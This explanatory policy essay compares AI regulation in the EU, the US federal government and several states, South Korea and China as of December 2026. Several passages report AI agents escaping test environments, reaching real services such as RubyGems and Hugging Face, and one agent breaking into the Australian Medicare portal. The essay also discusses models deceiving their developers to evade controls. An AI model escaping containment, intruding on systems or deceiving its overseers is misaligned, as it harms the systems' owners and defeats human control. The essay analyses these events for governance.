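The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the law did not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Recital 25 explains that legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom, and it extends the exemption to product-oriented testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the researcher Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as "product legislation". On this reading,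 even a model that has already hacked somebody is not yet a product if it has never been on the market.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk, including loss of control, apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Recital 110 supports this, stating that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The duty to notify the Commission also supports it, because a developer must give notice once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it can know this before training is finished.

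Neither reading fits the text perfectly. If the exemption covers all testing before release, it is hard to see how a developer could have duties from the start of training. If those duties always apply, the exemption has very little effect for the largest models. A possible compromise is that the duties cover the whole life of a model that eventually reaches the market, including its earlier tests. But a developer could then avoid these duties by never releasing the model, even if it were among the most dangerous.

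*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The phrase refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, such as testing a hiring tool on actual applicants. A model that breaks out of a closed test is not in such a trial, even if it reaches a real site such as Hugging Face.

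Companies may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the exemption in Article 2(8) covers the time before any deployment, even internal deployment. The exemption might therefore not apply if an escaped agent was doing real work for its developer. Apollo Research sees some uncertainty, because the Act's scope covers "putting into service" for AI systems but mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models.

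The Commission could avoid part of the dispute by concentrating on models that were already on sale, or on how the companies assessed risks in general. Stanciuc reports that officials may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Separately, Soares writes that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

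On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

Regulators could also use the code of practice. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that they check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Commission could ask about those commitments without first deciding when a model becomes a product. But to fine a company, it would still have to show that the company broke the Act itself.

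## Which tradition shaped law in the United States and other countries

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Presidents have set federal AI policy through executive orders, which mainly direct government agencies and which later presidents can cancel. The states have passed most of the AI rules that bind companies. Trustworthy AI shaped early state laws on discrimination and risk management, but its influence has declined since 2025. AI safety shaped later state laws on the most capable models, as well as the main bills now before Congress. South Korea and China have combined the two traditions.

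### The 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its title included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and its text drew on both traditions. It had sections on civil rights, privacy, consumers and workers. For example, it directed the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring.

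The strictest provision came from the AI safety tradition. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, developers had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and share the results of their safety tests. By the usual estimate, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the US threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text.

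The order therefore gave the two traditions unequal force. It required companies to report on dangerous capabilities, but mostly directed agencies to write guidance on discrimination.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but never finished it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the replacement, Executive Order 14179, was about "removing barriers" to American leadership. The duty to report ended, but NIST's framework survived because it didn't depend on Biden's order.

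### Executive Order 14409 and the industry accord

The administration changed its position after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, officials had spent the previous months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a procedure:

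1. Agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences first.

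Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorize any licensing requirement. It does not contain the words "trustworthy", "safety", "fairness" or "privacy". The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning protection against external threats such as cyberattacks.

That describes the vocabulary well, but the design closely resembles a frontier safety framework, with a capability threshold, a test and a delay before release. It covers only one kind of catastrophic misuse and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control.

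The Research Service also notes that developers could decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. In practice, the government has intervened more than the order suggests. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a licensing bill as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does.

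A presidential memorandum of 5 June uses terms from both traditions. It requires AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Reliable" and "robust" are standard on trustworthy AI lists, while "steerable" and "controllable" are closer to AI safety.

In late September the White House added an accord with AI companies. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, and its first deadlines came only on 3 December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI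 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The control standards will go further than the June order if they deal with models that escape their operators, but nobody will be able to enforce them.

### State laws that reward companies for following NIST

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the law's rules for high-risk systems would have required the retailer with the hiring tool to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", assess the tool's impact, run a risk-management program, and give applicants notices and explanations.

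The law named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging the risk-management program. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defence if it otherwise followed one of them. These provisions would have given NIST's voluntary framework legal weight, but the framework sets no numerical limits. If a retailer had knowingly launched its tool with shortlisting rates of 30% for men and 21% for women, a court would therefore have had to decide whether the retailer had taken reasonable care.

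Colorado's law never took effect. The governor called for changes as soon as it passed, and the legislature later delayed it to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado's is the only state law named in the order, and according to the order, a ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to "produce false results".

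This argument has some merit, since a law that required equal approval rates for groups with different repayment rates would force the bank to make some wrong decisions. But Colorado's law required reasonable care, not equal approval rates. The argument also assumes that a model's results are true, which is doubtful if the training data reflects past discrimination.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to LawFuel, the federal government had never tried to invalidate a state AI law before. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement three days after the Justice Department joined. LawFuel adds that the judge was granting a joint motion, so the order did not find the law unconstitutional.

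The legislature then replaced the law by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. The original law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive". Federal pressure probably sped up the change, but the lopsided votes, after two years of complaints within the state, suggest the law was unlikely to last anyway.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It removes the duty of care, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. Colorado has therefore kept transparency requirements but lost its strongest rule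 on fairness, and companies have much less to gain from showing that they followed NIST.

Texas took a narrower approach from the start. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or violate constitutional rights. A difference in outcomes does not prove intent, so the retailer's nine-point gap alone would not violate the law.

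The Texas law also lets a company avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own review process and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. The profile is an odd choice for a law that covers every kind of AI, since it was not written for tools that score job applicants. The profile includes the risk of chemical and biological weapons, but the Texas law uses it to judge a company's internal procedures and doesn't require any test for dangerous capabilities.

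### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on the same day as the Texas law. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold from Biden's order. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

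The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
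- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 includes both loss of control and catastrophic misuse in its text and ties them to specific duties, whereas in the EU's AI Act they appear only in the preamble. But SB 53 would not cover a biased hiring tool, even if it rejected 100,000 women.

The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards but requires them to publish their choices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. That evidence can then inform stricter laws.

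New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now closely resembles SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The weakest part of these laws may be the definition of an incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under SB 53 unless the agent had also deceived the company. Singer and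 colleagues recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53's penalties are also modest. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's maximum fines rise with a company's turnover.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 to preempt state AI laws (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

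A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so this order puts indirect pressure on states. Besides creating the litigation task force, it tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also asks federal regulators to look for ways existing federal law might override state rules. The list must include laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. That requirement could be used against SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

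The order also called for a bill to override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could cover three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override.

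The draft was stricter than the state laws in some ways. It did not require actual harm for a critical safety incident, and its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the damage to come from a single incident. If a model helped 60 people each poison one victim, those would be 60 separate incidents under SB 53, each far below the limit, but the draft could have counted them together. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers, which is one of the clearest warning signs of loss of control.

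In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally let states regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Colorado could still have regulated hiring tools, but the bill would have overridden any new state law modeled on SB 53.

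### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues report that three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a marked change from the summer.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
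| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

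All three bills start from the concerns of AI safety. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents". When Jacobs released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, she mentioned models that break out of test environments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

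The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over the development of frontier models. The European expert group wanted oversight partly to protect people from automated decisions, but Hashim and colleagues say the Act's requirement could be used to ban fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest but criticize its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, because Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

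None of these bills is close to becoming law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help, but the president, who prefers voluntary agreements, could still veto a bill.

Some members of Congress want to keep evaluations voluntary. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would set up a center at NIST to test models for cyber, chemical, biological and similar risks. The center would get $20 million a year and have no power to regulate, and no government could use the information companies shared with it to regulate them. It would also work on robustness and interpretability but would have no stated duties on fairness, so this bill, too, keeps the parts of the trustworthy AI list that are useful for security.

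### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its full title refers to building a foundation for trust. It has two separate triggers, much like the EU's AI Act.

The first is how the AI is used. "High-impact" AI includes systems for hiring, lending, health care and energy. A Korean bank with a loan model would have to manage the model's risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records.

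The second trigger is computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations set by decree. Developers of systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act gives loss of control and biological weapons less prominence than SB 53 does. It is broad, but its fines are at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large company could easily afford, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

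A Chinese national technical committee on cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework as nonbinding guidance in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version lists risks such as bias, poor explainability and weak robustness alongside help with weapons and the possibility that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version puts trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control into a single principle. No official American or European framework described earlier combines the two so directly.

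China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and improve transparency, but also to uphold "core socialist values". A related technical standard sets a numerical threshold, which NIST never did. Testers must put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Much of this test covers political and other forbidden content, so a precise threshold can be used to enforce censorship as well as fairness.

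### The laws side by side

| Law or policy | Status in December 2026 | Vocabulary | Trigger | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Both | 10²⁶ operations for reports; various uses for guidance | Report training and safety tests |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | In force | Security | Advanced cyber capabilities | None for companies; voluntary access for up to 30 days |
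| Colorado act of 2024 | Repealed before it took effect | Trustworthy AI | High-risk use, such as hiring | Reasonable care against discrimination; risk management |
| Colorado act of 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Trustworthy AI, mainly transparency | Automated tools that influence important decisions | Transparency, documentation, consumer rights |
| Texas act | Took effect in January 2026 | Trustworthy AI | Intent to cause listed harms | Do not develop or use AI for those purposes |
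| California SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | AI safety | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a risk framework and reports; report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | AI safety | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | AI safety | Frontier models | Evaluations; the government can block a model |
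| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Took effect in January 2026 | Both | High-impact use, or 10²⁶ operations | Oversight and explanations, or risk management over the system's life |
| China's governance framework | Voluntary guidance | Both | None | None |

Laws based on trustworthy AI usually apply to particular uses of AI, while those based on AI safety usually apply to models. The Texas act is an exception because whether it applies depends on intent.

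### What a count of documents can show

A table of ten entries depends on who chose them, and a systematic count can correct for that. The best-known such count is the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For its first version, in 2024, researchers found 43 existing classifications of AI risk. They extracted 777 separate risks from these and sorted them into seven domains and 23 narrower categories.

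| Category | Share of documents that mention it |
| --- | --- |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 61% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 54% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 46% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 27% |

Except for transparency, the concerns of trustworthy AI appear in slightly more of the documents than those of AI safety. Nearly half of the documents mention AI with conflicting goals, an idea that NIST's 2023 framework leaves out. But these documents are classifications of risk, many of them by academics, so the count mostly shows what researchers worry about and doesn't measure what governments have put into law.

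AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University, is more relevant to that question because it collects laws, bills and other policies. Its staff read each document and tag the risks it addresses, such as bias, privacy and security. Most of the collection is American, so its totals would be of little use for studying Korea or China.

Even a perfect count of laws would be a poor measure of influence. The eleven bills that cleared committees this summer would add eleven to the count, though none has changed what any company must do. Colorado's 2024 act, counted as a discrimination law, never took effect, yet it would count as much as SB 53, which already binds several of the largest AI developers. A count also cannot show where legislators got an idea. A law against biased hiring tools may owe more to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 than to any list of AI principles.

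Copied wording is better evidence of influence. Colorado and Texas named NIST's documents in their laws. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds, so the bill's sponsors started from California's definition even though they set out to replace a patchwork of state rules.
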